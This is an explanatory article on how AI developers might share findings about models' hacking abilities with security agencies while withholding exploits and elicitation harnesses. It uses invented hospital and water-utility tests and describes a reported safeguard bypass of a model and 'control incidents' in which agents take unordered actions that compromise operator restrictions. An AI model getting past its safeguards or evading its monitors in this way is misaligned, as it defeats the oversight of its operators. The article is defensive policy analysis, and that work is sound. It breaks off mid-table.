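# Sharing conclusions about AI risks with security agencies without sharing reusable attack methods

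## What security agencies are told about AI risks, and why the level of detail matters

AI developers, government institutes and independent researchers test advanced AI models for dangerous capabilities, such as breaking into a computer network without human help or guiding a novice through hazardous chemistry. Some of the results go to security agencies, which are government bodies for intelligence, defence or cybersecurity. Testers usually show that a model can carry out an attack by getting it to carry one out in a closed environment, so they end up with a working attack as well as a judgement about the risk. They then have to decide how much of the attack to share with the agency.

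### How a test yields a conclusion and a method

A finding is what a test of an AI system showed about a risk, together with the evidence and methods behind it. The simplest tests are sets of questions. Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI models, made one called DualChem with a US government testing centre, as FedScoop reported in *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. It has 600 questions on chemistry with both harmless and harmful uses, and Scale tested roughly 30 leading models on it. They generally got about half of the questions right, and the best got about 67 per cent. The researchers wanted to measure "uplift", the help a model gives someone beyond what that person already knows. Scale keeps the questions private because models learn widely distributed tests, which inflates their scores. The scores can easily be shared without the questions.

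To test hacking ability, testers build a practice network, give the model a goal inside it and record whether the model reaches it. A language model alone only produces text, so they put it in a harness, which is software that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts. They also want a model whose guardrails don't make it refuse, since they can't learn about its ability from a refusal. Reuters' *Microsoft, Google and xAI to give US government early access* reports that developers frequently give government testers versions with reduced guardrails. Getting a model to show its full ability is called elicitation. It covers prompts, tools, extra training, the number of attempts and the computing budget, and a capable model can look harmless if elicitation is weak.

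In a hypothetical test, a developer puts its new model into a replica of a hospital group's network and instructs it to take control. The model succeeds in 14 of 40 separate runs, compared with 1 of 40 for the developer's previous model. It gets in through a previously unreported flaw in a remote-access product that real hospitals use. To do so, it writes an exploit, which is a working procedure or program that uses a specific flaw to attack a system.

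The success rate in this invented finding is 35 per cent per run. If attempts are independent, an attacker who can try five times has about an 88 per cent chance of succeeding at least once (1 − (1 − 0.35)⁵). An agency told only the 35 per cent figure may therefore misjudge the threat unless it also learns what counted as an attempt, but sharing that detail already discloses a small part of the elicitation method.

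When the hypothetical developer finishes testing, it has a conclusion it can state in one sentence, along with prompts, a harness, transcripts and an exploit that would work on hospitals outside the test. Much of this material is reusable method, meaning any part of a finding that would save someone real work in carrying out an attack, on the tested target or another. The developer can share the finding at three levels of detail.

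| Level of detail | What the agency receives | The invented finding at this level |
|---|---|---|
| Aggregate judgement | A statement of what the model can do, how reliably and with what confidence, without the methods | "The model can take over a hospital network unaided in about a third of attempts; our confidence is moderate." |
| Redacted report | The evaluation report without the reusable methods, and with a mark at every removal | The test design, the 40 outcomes and the comparison with the older model, with marked gaps in place of the prompts, the exploit and the product's name |
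| Full technical detail | Everything needed to repeat the result | The prompts, harness, transcripts, exploit and replica network themselves |

Each step down the table gives the agency more to check and more to reuse.

The recipient matters because some security agencies attack as well as defend. The US National Security Agency (NSA) protects the government's most sensitive networks and also breaks into foreign ones to collect intelligence. OODA Loop's *NSA sets 2035 post-quantum cryptography deadline; Joint Advisories with CISA and FBI* (2022) noted that the NSA had always shared its leader, a military officer, with Cyber Command, the armed forces' command for operations in cyberspace. If such an agency receives an attack method as evidence of a threat, it can also use that method in its own attacks.

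### Executive Order 14409

The main formal channel in the United States dates from Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. In section 3, he gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which looks after civilian networks, 60 days to set up two things in consultation with other offices.

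One is a classified process for testing how well AI models can hack. The agencies also set a threshold on those tests, above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA makes that designation after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others. Developers and researchers learn of the assessments only "as appropriate".

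The other is a voluntary framework for developers. A developer can ask the government whether a model still in development meets the designation. It can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before the model's planned release to other trusted partners, and can help choose those partners, who get early access to strengthen critical infrastructure. Trump expressly ruled out using the section to create a mandatory licence or clearance for new models.

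The program is less voluntary than it looks. Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute think tank, said in Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA*, "You can decline the program. You can't decline the label." An earlier draft of the order had a 90-day window, which Trump rejected because he feared for the American lead over China.

Section 3 covers access to models and does not require developers to hand over their own prompts, harnesses or exploits. In practice, access to a model may be hard to separate from access to those materials. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, expected participating companies to face more probing questions about their red-teaming results, meaning what their own mock attackers found. It interpreted the 30 days as time for agencies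 to probe models for offensive as well as defensive uses. An agency with access to the model can also run its own tests, and perhaps rebuild what the developer withheld.

According to the same briefing, federal systems become a target for attackers if they accumulate sensitive model details and threat data. Even a developer that fully trusts the NSA's intentions could therefore prefer not to have its exploit stored there.

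Outsiders cannot see the terms that determine whether the agencies may reuse what they receive. Trump made access subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, use and nondisclosure, and left the framework to set them. Constantin reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026) that the White House said it had met the 1 August deadline for the framework but would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen it or when companies would use it. A month later, Hale's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (2026) reported a lawsuit against federal agencies and criticism of the framework from the group Protect Democracy. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) also found no public release.

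A columnist at Semafor defended part of the secrecy. He argued that the scheme's real value is the head start it gives the government in both offensive cyber capabilities and defences, which a government would want to keep private anyway. This is a fair reason to keep test content secret, but a weaker reason to keep the handling rules secret. If he is right, a developer who wants its finding used only for defence has reason to worry. Someone outside the scheme with a finding to report cannot tell from any published rule which officials would read it, or whether an offensive unit could ask for a copy.

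A remark by Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, added to this uncertainty. He said that the agency was in talks with developers to get "access to all the models", DiMolfetta (2026) reported on 27 August in *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*. Access could mean using a service the company hosts, running the model inside a government-controlled environment, or using it to test the security of classified networks, according to ExecutiveGov's *Tim Kosiba* (2026). Kosiba did not name the companies or confirm that any had already given the NSA an unreleased model. The testing programme itself has an exception to "all", because the White House told developers that it would leave out open-weight models, whose internal parameters anyone can download.

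Kosiba was speaking about acquiring AI as well as assessing it. According to the Congressional Research Service, a national security memorandum that Trump issued three days after the order directs officials to make the most advanced models broadly available to national security staff. The NSA therefore assesses the hacking ability of AI models and may also use it.

### CAISI and AISI

Developers can also turn to civilian testers such as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Department of Commerce. It signed access agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024, when it was called the US AI Safety Institute, and with Google, Microsoft and xAI in 2026. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to Reuters. It became the Center for Advancing Innovation and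 Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in autumn 2026, after Trump ordered departments to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’* treats the change as branding, since the legal definition stayed the same.

A finding that a developer gives to CAISI may not stay on the civilian side. The centre's task is to lead unclassified evaluations and to coordinate with the Department of Defense and the intelligence community on methods and assessments, according to its official description, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* reported that the 2026 agreements allow testing in classified environments.

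The centre is also moving closer to the White House. In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that three of the centre's senior officials would move there. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked CAISI staff to report informally to one of its offices, according to América TeVé's *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*. Critics quoted in that article fear that officials could alter or suppress the centre's findings, while others expect the centre to gain prominence and perhaps funding.

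CAISI has so few resources that it may struggle to repeat a costly test even with full technical detail, and may have to rely on the developer's own account. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to the Associated Press's figures. *Microsoft, Google and xAI will let the government test their AI models* cites Jessica Ji of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology as saying that the centre lacks the staff and computing power of the big companies.

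CAISI's UK counterpart is the AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that also tests advanced models. Microsoft has signed similar agreements with both institutes, which have also worked together, according to NIST's news listings. A developer reporting findings may therefore be dealing with two governments, and has to agree with each on whether material may be shared with the other.

### What developers have undertaken to report

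The commitments developers made to the Trump administration in 2026 concern access and internal controls more than reporting findings. Six companies, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, are carrying out a voluntary accord with the White House. They agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). None of the reported milestones requires the companies to send the results of dangerous-capability tests to a security agency.

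The agencies have asked for more than that about what they call control incidents, in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise its operator's restrictions. On 16 October CAISI, CISA and an NSA centre for AI security published ten voluntary practices for these incidents. They want companies to share information on them, and on near misses, with both CAISI and the NSA, as The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reported. An incident report poses the same problem as a test result, because anyone who wants to get past similar monitors can use a full account of how an agent did it. The rules may change again soon, as Trump's Super Intelligence Force, under the Director of National Intelligence, has 120 days to make recommendations, and its remit includes how AI companies report breaches.

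### A public warning without the details

In December 2026, the NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptographic systems in current use, as Matishak and Martin reported in *Feds* (2026). The agencies added that these posed no "immediate and widespread threat". The NSA did not specify the systems or the exact nature of the discoveries (Paoletto, *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*, 2026). In a post quoted in La Nación's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade encryption systems*, Matthew Prince, the head of the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, confirmed that his firm had received a briefing and could not yet give all the details.

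The warning was enough for the NSA to tell operators of national security systems to speed up their move to encryption that can withstand quantum computers, and eight large technology companies backed the call. But outsiders could not judge from it how serious the threat was. In a statement of its own, the NSA had written of a "significant threat", and ITPro's *Confused by warnings?* read the two statements as a disagreement. Steve Povolny of the security company Exabeam thought they addressed different questions: whether anyone can break well-implemented encryption today, and whether an adversary can store traffic now and decrypt it later.

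Days earlier, Anthropic had instead published its findings in four papers, after showing them to outside cryptographers and the US government. Martin (2026) explained in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that one paper describes new methods by which a quantum computer could attack two of the newer encryption standards, while the other three support the security of that family of systems. Rumours that an AI had broken widely used encryption had circulated for two weeks before publication. Once the papers were out, cryptographers could check the claim and say that it posed no immediate threat. Publishing the attack carried little immediate risk because it was far beyond the capability of any existing machine. Matishak and Martin could not establish whether the agencies' warning referred to this work.

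The hypothetical hospital finding can't be published this way because its exploit works now. The developer could send the NSA only the aggregate judgement, which would keep the exploit and the harness from an agency that could use them in attacks, but the agency would then have to take the 14 successes in 40 runs on trust. Sending everything would let the agency check the claim and also use the attack. Does withholding the methods limit a finding to defensive use while still letting the agency assess the threat?

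## Establishing what the agency has to decide

A developer can work out how much to share by asking what the agency will do with the finding. If a one-sentence judgement is enough for the agency to decide, sending the exploit as well adds danger and no benefit. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) proposes that US officials and developers sort reports on dangerous AI capabilities along these lines. It suggests the Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization, a scheme in which each organisation ranks a software flaw by the decision it faces, instead of relying on one severity score for everybody.

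Most decisions depend on the same facts: who could carry out the attack, what it would cost them, how often it would work, how soon they could do it, and how sure the developer is. The developer can state all of these without revealing a working method, but some decisions also require part of the method.

### Five decisions and the detail they require

To warn the people who run hospital networks, an agency has to know which systems are at risk and whether attackers could strike now or only after the model's release. It doesn't need an exact success rate, since 10 successes in 40 runs would justify the same warning as 14. The reporter doesn't have to be certain either, because a hospital that isn't warned could lose its network, which is much worse than doing some unnecessary work. The agency doesn't need the exploit, but it would like the name of the remote-access product. Publishing that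 name would also tell attackers where to look, so until a fix exists, the agency may prefer to advise hospitals to restrict remote access in general. The NSA did something similar in its December warning on encryption, telling operators to move faster without naming the affected systems.

Setting a model's risk class takes more information. To compare a finding with the threshold for a covered frontier model, an official has to know how many attempts the model had, what tools and computing budget it used, whether a person helped, and how other models did on the same test. If the new model took over the replica network in 14 of 40 runs and public models had already done so in 12 of 40, the new model would add little to the danger. Fourteen successes in 40 runs also couldn't settle whether the model passes a threshold of 30 per cent, because the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere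 from about 22 to 50 per cent (a 95 per cent confidence interval by Wilson's method).

How much the developer has to disclose about its elicitation depends on the result. If the model succeeds fourteen times, the agency knows it can do the task, however the testers got it to. Forty failures are only weak evidence that it can't unless the agency knows how hard the testers tried, and a developer that wants to avoid the label has a motive not to try very hard.

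An agency deciding whether to spend its money on protecting hospitals or water companies needs to know which attackers gain from the model and what an attack costs them. Suppose each run in the invented test costs $700 in computing. At a 35 per cent success rate, an attacker would pay about $2,000 per successful attack on average (700 ÷ 0.35), which a small criminal gang could afford. The agency also needs to know how many kinds of target the attack works on and when cheaper models will be able to do the same. Budgets take a long time to change, so early notice is very useful. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, has proposed that developers share the precursors of a dangerous capability as soon as they identify them, before they deploy the model.

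The vendor of the remote-access product must be able to reproduce a flaw to fix it. The agency only has to know whose product it is, how bad the flaw is and whether the vendor has confirmed it. Flaws in AI models can involve many more companies, because developers build one model into many products and the same trick may work on several models. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) proposed a coordination centre that would pass each report to the organisations able to act on it. It also warned that reporting a flaw before it is repaired is riskier when the flaw transfers between systems.

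To detect an attack in progress, a monitoring team has to know what traces the model's attack leaves on a network, such as an unusual sequence of logins. A reader can infer part of the method from these traces, but the team usually does not need the exploit itself.

| Decision | What the agency must know | How sure the reporter must be | Method needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warn operators | Which kind of system is at risk, who could attack it, and whether they could do so now | Moderately, as a mistaken warning costs little | None |
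| Set a model's risk class | How often the model succeeds, with what attempts, budget and human help, and how other models do on the same test | Very, as a mistake can block a safe model or release a dangerous one | The test conditions, but no exploit |
| Allocate defensive resources | Which attackers gain, the cost per successful attack, the range of targets, and when the ability will spread | Moderately, as the agency can change its plans later | None |
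| Get a flaw fixed | Whose product it is, how severe the flaw is, and how soon attackers could find it | Sure enough for the vendor to start work | None for the agency; the vendor needs enough to reproduce the flaw |
| Detect an attack in progress | Who is likely to use the attack, how soon, and what traces it leaves | Very sure of the traces, as false alarms swamp a monitoring team | The traces, which give away part of the method |

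### How intelligence services separate a conclusion from its source

Intelligence analysts have long had to convince readers of a conclusion without exposing its sources. In the United States, their rules come from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the intelligence agencies, including the NSA. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), also known as Intelligence Community Directive 203, requires analysts to describe the quality of the sources and methods behind a judgement. They consider the source's access, expertise, motives and possible bias, the age of the information, and whether somebody may be deceiving them.

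They put this in a "source descriptor", a short account kept separate from the citation that identifies the source. An analyst might write that an informant attends a ministry's meetings, has reported accurately for three years and wants money. This tells the reader how far to trust him without naming him, although each detail narrows down who he could be. Under ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products* (Directive 206), analysts should keep some sourcing information in copies for readers with lower clearance, altering or removing details where necessary. The hypothetical developer could write in its own descriptor that its staff ran the test last month with full access to the model, that no outsider has repeated it, and that the company has a commercial interest in how the agency classes the model.

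Directive 203 also defines terms for probability. "Unlikely" means a 20 to 45 per cent chance, and "very likely" means 80 to 95 per cent. The hospital attack is therefore "unlikely" to succeed on a single attempt but "very likely" (about 88 per cent) to succeed at least once in five attempts. Two officials who each saw only one of these phrases could reach opposite decisions. Analysts must also not give a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers confuse the two. For example, a developer may be highly confident that an attack works a third of the time, or have only weak evidence that it nearly always works.

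Analysts can also write a tear line. On paper reports, this was a line across the page with a second version of the report below it, which the reader could tear off and pass to people without clearance for the rest. ODNI's *Tearline Production and Dissemination* (Directive 209, 2012) defines tear lines as the parts of a report that give its substance without identifying "sensitive sources, methods, or other operational information". The facts and judgements in a tear line must be consistent with the original, so an agency can't exaggerate or soften the conclusion when it removes the source.

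If a report has no tear line, another agency can ask for one. The requester must state how it intends to use the text and who will read it. The originating agency generally has seven days to answer, or 24 hours if a threat is imminent, and must justify a refusal, which the requester can appeal. Tear lines for unevaluated reports of domestic threats label the source "potentially credible" if the reporting agency has a basis for believing it, and "undetermined" if the agency has too little information to tell. If the reporting agency later changes its assessment, it must inform the recipients. Developers could also ask agencies how they intend to use the information, since an agency that only wants to warn hospitals does not need an exploit.

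Other parts of the arrangement don't carry over to AI findings. When the NSA writes a tear line, it keeps the full report on file, where cleared officials can check it. When a developer withholds its methods, nobody in the government has the original. The word "methods" also means something different. Intelligence agencies protect their own methods of collecting information, but they have good reason to share an enemy's methods of attack, because defenders need them. Directive 209 requires an unclassified tear line for unevaluated threat reports that identify methods of attack. In a test of an AI model, the method of collecting evidence is the attack, so a developer that withholds it also withholds something defenders might use.

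### What researchers have proposed that governments receive

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024), an early proposal, lists what developers should report and to whom. Details of how a company builds and deploys a model would go only to government. Evidence of risks and the measures against them would go to government, other participating developers and independent experts. Evidence of cybersecurity risks includes the results of mock attacks, signs that a model can find and exploit flaws, and incidents in which it did so.

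The scheme protects trade secrets better than it prevents reuse. Developers share a model's architecture only with the government, but under the biosecurity list, rival developers and outside experts also receive details of the scaffolding (software much like a harness) and the extra training that testers used to bring out the model's abilities. Kolt and colleagues recognised that a report's intended recipients could misuse it. They suggested that a developer might tell only some government bodies about a dangerous capability, and favoured recipients with good information security, technical competence, the capacity to act and independence. A security agency could have all these qualities and still use a disclosed method in its own attacks.

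*Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026) proposes a permanent centre where the government and AI companies would exchange threat information, much of it classified. The government would use tear lines to share intelligence with company staff who lack clearance. Companies would share capability findings, patterns of suspicious behaviour, and high-risk prompts and outputs, but no proprietary information or logs that identify users. Some high-risk prompts are reusable attack methods, so these limits protect privacy and company secrets more than they control the spread of attacks. Hersman would keep the centre out of foreign intelligence collection, which helps, but she also wants the NSA to participate in the centre.

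In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) weighed the accuracy of an evaluation against the exposure of information. They set out three levels of detail that a developer could give about its own tests to outside evaluators who test a model before its release. At the minimum level, the developer makes assertions or answers yes-or-no questions. OpenAI, for example, told the testing organisation METR that METR's findings did not contradict its internal results. A substantial disclosure adds a description of the test method, the sample size and confidence intervals. A comprehensive one includes full reports and transcripts. These levels correspond roughly to an aggregate judgement, a redacted report and full technical detail.

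Transcripts let evaluators catch faulty methods and misleading results, but they can also reveal hazardous details, such as weaknesses in a model's safeguards. Charnock and colleagues therefore suggested that developers cut sensitive information that isn't core to the results, or show high-risk reports only to evaluators with strong security. They thought developers could already offer a middle level of access, including a detailed description of test methods and some ability to retrain the model, at little security risk. But they regarded an evaluator using the model for a cyberattack as an extreme case. A developer can't assume this would be an extreme case for an agency with an offensive role, so giving such an agency the middle level of access may be riskier.

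### When an agency needs to see more

An agency that can't see the attack method may dismiss a true claim or mistake a narrow problem for a broad one. A dispute over two Anthropic models in June 2026 showed how much can depend on the scope of a problem. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model, but Fable 5 has stronger safeguards. On 12 June, the US government barred foreign nationals from using either, and Anthropic switched both off for everyone because it couldn't verify its users' nationality.

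According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), officials acted after learning of a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used it to identify software flaws. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. When Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models, many weaker ones found the same flaws, and every model it tested could produce the same demonstration. The government lifted the controls on 30 June. This account comes from a company defending its product, but Hersman also thought the two sides had no shared factual basis and improvised the rules.

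The dispute doesn't show that officials needed the method. They may already have had it, since Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that somebody had apparently shared one bypass with the government. Anthropic complained that it had itself received only verbal evidence. If its account is right, officials lacked a comparison with other models, which could have been reported in one sentence. Making that comparison requires running the technique on those models, but the developer or an independent tester could do this, and an agency has several ways to check their claim without receiving the method.

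Anthropic has since proposed four criteria for judging a bypass: how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it allows, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. A reporter can score a bypass on all four without describing the technique. The agency still has to trust whoever did the scoring, and a developer scoring a bypass of its own model has an incentive to score it low.

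The objection therefore holds when the agency has to set a risk class and receives only an aggregate judgement. The agency needs at least a redacted report with the test conditions and the comparison, and preferably access to the model so that it can run its own tests. Charnock and colleagues expected that evaluators who can only query a model and get minimal information about it would provide only basic assurance. The agency still does not need the exploit, because it is classifying the model, not the flaw the model found.

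For allocating resources, the objection applies only to scope. An agency might move money to hospitals when every organisation that uses the same remote-access product is at risk. A list of the kinds of target the testers did and didn't try would prevent much of this error, and the agency can correct the rest as further reports come in.

The objection doesn't hold for warnings, because intelligence agencies already circulate threat reports that nobody has evaluated, and label them as unevaluated. But operators would stop listening to an agency that passed on many false alarms, so a developer whose earlier reports proved wrong may have to offer more evidence.

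For repair, the vendor's need for more than a summary matters more than the agency's doubts. Once the vendor has used the details to reproduce the flaw, it can also confirm to the agency that the claim is true. The objection holds for detection, because a monitoring team that knows the traces of only one successful run may miss an attack that takes another route. In the hospital example, the team needs the traces from all 14 successful runs, and somebody has to extract them from the transcripts without passing on the prompts or the exploit.

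## Separating the reusable parts of a finding from the rest

Once a developer knows what the agency has to decide, it can work out which pieces of its finding would help someone carry out an attack. It can divide the finding into six parts and grade each with the same four questions before choosing how much to send. Labelling a whole report "safe" or "sensitive" doesn't work well, because one line in a page of harmless results can reveal the attack, and a folder of attack code can contain cost figures that the agency needs.

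### Six parts and four questions

The hospital example compared two models. In a second invented example, a developer tests one model with two different harnesses against a simulated water utility. With a harness built for this kind of attack, the model takes control of the utility in 6 of 20 attempts, at $400 each. With a plain harness, it succeeds in 0 of 20. The successful attempts use two flaws that the vendor of a common remote-access product hasn't yet fixed.

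This invented finding has the following parts:

- The claim is the conclusion in words: the model can take control of a water utility without human help.
- The measured results are the 6 successes in 20, the 0 in 20 and the $400.
- The description of the task covers where the model starts, what it has to achieve, what counts as control and what help it gets.
- The elicitation is mainly the purpose-built harness and its prompts.
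- The exploit is the working program that uses the two flaws.
- The details of the target are the product's name and version, the location of the flaws and the layout of the network.

Some files contain more than one part of a finding. *Cochise* (Happe and Cito, 2026) provides a small harness for testing attacks on office networks, together with logs of its runs. Each log records the prompts, the model's replies, the cost of every call to the model, and the commands with their output. A similar log from the invented test would contain the measured results, the elicitation and the exploit, so the developer would have to split it before grading the parts.

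For each part of a finding, the developer asks whether it works on other targets or models, how much time it saves a skilled person, how long it stays useful, and whether the recipient could get it elsewhere.

Experiments can partly show whether a part of a finding works elsewhere. In *Incalmo*, Singer, Lucas and colleagues (2025) tested a purpose-built attack harness on 40 simulated networks of 22 to 50 computers. With the harness, the model Claude Sonnet 4 captured at least one important machine or set of data in 37 networks, compared with 3 when it used the best existing system they tried. The harness also worked with several other models, but it may work less well on new targets. Anthropic, whose staff took part in the research, noted that some tools in an earlier version suited only the test scenarios, and that an attacker would need to add others for real networks.

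The skilled time saved is harder to measure. In Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure*, a US national laboratory estimated that Claude and a harness took three hours to reconstruct an attack on a simulated water treatment plant, instead of several weeks. That estimate covers the model and the harness together, and the laboratory had to build the harness first. Comparison with a plain harness isolates the harness's contribution. If the choice of harness made no difference in the invented test, all six successes would fall among the purpose-built harness's 20 attempts only about 1 per cent of the time. The harness therefore probably matters, and its value to others is roughly the time a skilled team would need to build one, including the dead ends.

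The answer to the last question depends on who receives the material. The NSA may already have an exploit for the remote-access product, while a small civilian office almost certainly doesn't. Since reports leak, the developer should also answer the question for people who might obtain a leaked copy.

A part of a finding that anyone can easily get elsewhere gets a low grade, regardless of the other answers. Any other part gets a high grade if it would save an attacker a lot of skilled work on real targets. How long a part stays useful determines when the developer grades it again, but it doesn't lower the current grade, because an exploit that will be useless in a month is still dangerous now.

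### How exploits and elicitation lose their value

Once the vendor fixes the flaw behind an exploit and operators install the fix, the exploit stops working for everyone who has a copy, including a security agency. If the invented attack needs both flaws, fixing either one stops it. A developer that reports the flaws to the vendor therefore also limits how long an agency could use the exploit.

The exploit still has some value after the repair is released, though. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, points out that attackers can start exploiting vulnerable systems once the patch and the flaw are public, while operators are still finding and updating their machines. Half-finished repairs also leave openings. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes a test in which one AI model built on the progress a different model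 had already made against a target, which saved time and money. RAND's researchers warned that agents may be able to do the same with partly patched systems. The exploit should keep its high grade until most operators have installed the repair, which could take a long time at utilities that can't easily shut down their equipment.

No vendor can issue a patch for an elicitation technique. A developer can train its next model to refuse such tasks or restrict who may use it, but it can't disable a harness that other people already have. Those people can connect the harness to another company's model, or to an open-weight model on their own computers. Singer and colleagues found that the design of their harness mattered more than model size, and that smaller models using it could successfully attack most of the networks. An agency that received the water utility harness could therefore run it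 on a cheaper model, or on a better one released later.

Elicitation techniques do become outdated in another way, because better models need less help. According to Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, the company stopped using the Incalmo harness in its simulated network tests because the model had improved, and gave the model an ordinary command line instead. It concluded that specialised harnesses "become less necessary" as models improve. Happe and Cito likewise describe how researchers replaced complex early harnesses with simpler ones. With Cochise, a harness of only 630 lines of code, each of the two leading models they tested took over the whole test network in 3 of 5 runs.

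Specialised harnesses are still useful, however. When Happe and Cito tried an even simpler general-purpose harness, the model got into the same network but no further, though they stressed that they had tried only one pairing of harness and model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with its ordinary command line captured nothing important in five of Anthropic's simulated networks. Harnesses also still help smaller models, which many organisations prefer for privacy or cost.

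An obsolete exploit no longer works, but a harness that is obsolete because models can manage without it means the attack has become easier for everyone. Withholding the harness can delay misuse until then, or until someone else builds one, but it can't remove the danger as a repair can.

Much of a harness may not be worth withholding. *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026) examined 72 runs in which strong models built harnesses to help weaker ones answer benchmark questions. It found that the most common techniques were simple precautions, such as making sure the weaker model gave its answer in the right format. The techniques that set the best harnesses apart required a deeper analysis of the task. These runs tested question answering, but the same division probably applies to attack harnesses, where the task analysis is a hacker's expertise. *Autonomous Active Directory Exploitation via Multi-Model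 Harness Orchestration* (2026) describes a harness in which each component stores an expert's commands, decision points and signs of success for one technique. A model without the harness has to reconstruct this from its training data, and often falls back on more familiar techniques.

The developer can therefore split the elicitation again, describing the ordinary engineering, such as how the harness stores notes or retries a failed command, and withholding the stored expertise. Even precautions for safe testing may need to be withheld. Without the harness, each of the three models in that study issued at least one command that would have locked user accounts on a real network. A control that prevents such commands protects the network during a test, but could also help an attacker avoid notice.

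### Hazards from ideas and hazards from data

Deleting details makes some parts of a finding safe to share but leaves others almost as dangerous. A typology in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011) helps explain why. He defines an information hazard as a risk from the spread, or potential spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. He distinguishes these hazards partly by the form the information takes. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, such as using nuclear fission to make a bomb, which may be all a suitably prepared person needs.

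The exploit in the invented finding is mostly a data hazard, so removing the program and the location of the flaws removes most of the danger. The claim is an idea hazard because, as Bostrom observed, merely showing that something is possible can make others more likely to succeed in repeating it. A developer can't remove this hazard from a report meant to tell the agency what is possible.

It can ask how much the claim adds to what people already know. In the water utility case, the claim would give an attacker few new ideas, because AISI had already published similar results. In AISI's tests, a version of Anthropic's model Mythos Preview completed one simulated network attack in 6 of 10 attempts and another in 3 of 10, according to ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*.

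A harness is both kinds of hazard. Its code and prompts are data, but its design may be an idea that fits in a sentence, as Incalmo's central idea does in the paper's summary. If a developer deletes the code but leaves a clear account of the design, a reader may need only tedious work to rebuild the harness.

Bostrom also describes attention hazards, where pointing to one especially potent possibility among many already known ones increases the risk. Naming the remote-access product would be an example. A clumsy attempt at secrecy can also draw attention, because an adversary who notices it may infer that the hidden idea is valuable.

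In his typology, Bostrom catalogues these hazards but expressly leaves aside how serious they are and how they compare with the benefits of sharing, so the developer still needs the four questions to judge both.

### Thurnherr's tiers and the *Singapore Consensus*

*Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) considers what the British and American AI safety institutes should tell their counterparts in other countries, and sorts the information into three tiers. The tiers depend on whether sharing the information would expose company secrets or advance research into AI capabilities, and whether a leak would increase risks to national security.

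The institutes should share "no brainers" by default, such as standards for evaluations, definitions of AI incidents and general testing software. They should decide case by case on the "gray area", which includes forecasts, most evaluation results for released models and detailed evaluation methods. Sharing these methods, which may contain the test tasks and the means of eliciting a dangerous ability, would let more institutes run tests, but a leak could help malicious actors elicit the same ability. "High trust" information includes detailed reports of break-ins at AI companies, access to unreleased models and the results of testing them. The institutes shouldn't share it with the whole network by default, though they might share it with particular allies.

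Thurnherr thus treats an unreleased model's test results as more sensitive than an elicitation method. That makes sense for her question, because early results could help foreign competitors, and companies might stop cooperating with the institutes if their results leaked. A developer reporting to an agency in its own country has the opposite priorities, because the agency needs the results before release and could reuse the elicitation method. Her tiers therefore can't simply be copied for this purpose. She expected her broad categories to have such limits and recommended that later researchers divide them more finely.

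The *Singapore Consensus* (2025) is a statement of research priorities that more than 100 participants from 11 countries discussed at a conference. It says that a company or country may have an interest in warning others when it discovers that a new system poses a global risk of criminal misuse. It adds that methods for eliciting more dangerous capabilities, "rather than just testing them", could be sensitive to share.

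This supports sending the claim and holding back the elicitation. But eliciting and testing are less distinct in practice. In the invented test, results from the plain harness alone would have suggested that the model couldn't take over the utility at all. The purpose-built harness made the test informative, but it is also the part an attacker would most want to steal.

### Grading the invented finding

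The developer of the invented finding might grade its parts as follows.

| Part | Works on other targets or models? | Skilled time saved | How long it stays useful | Available elsewhere? | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
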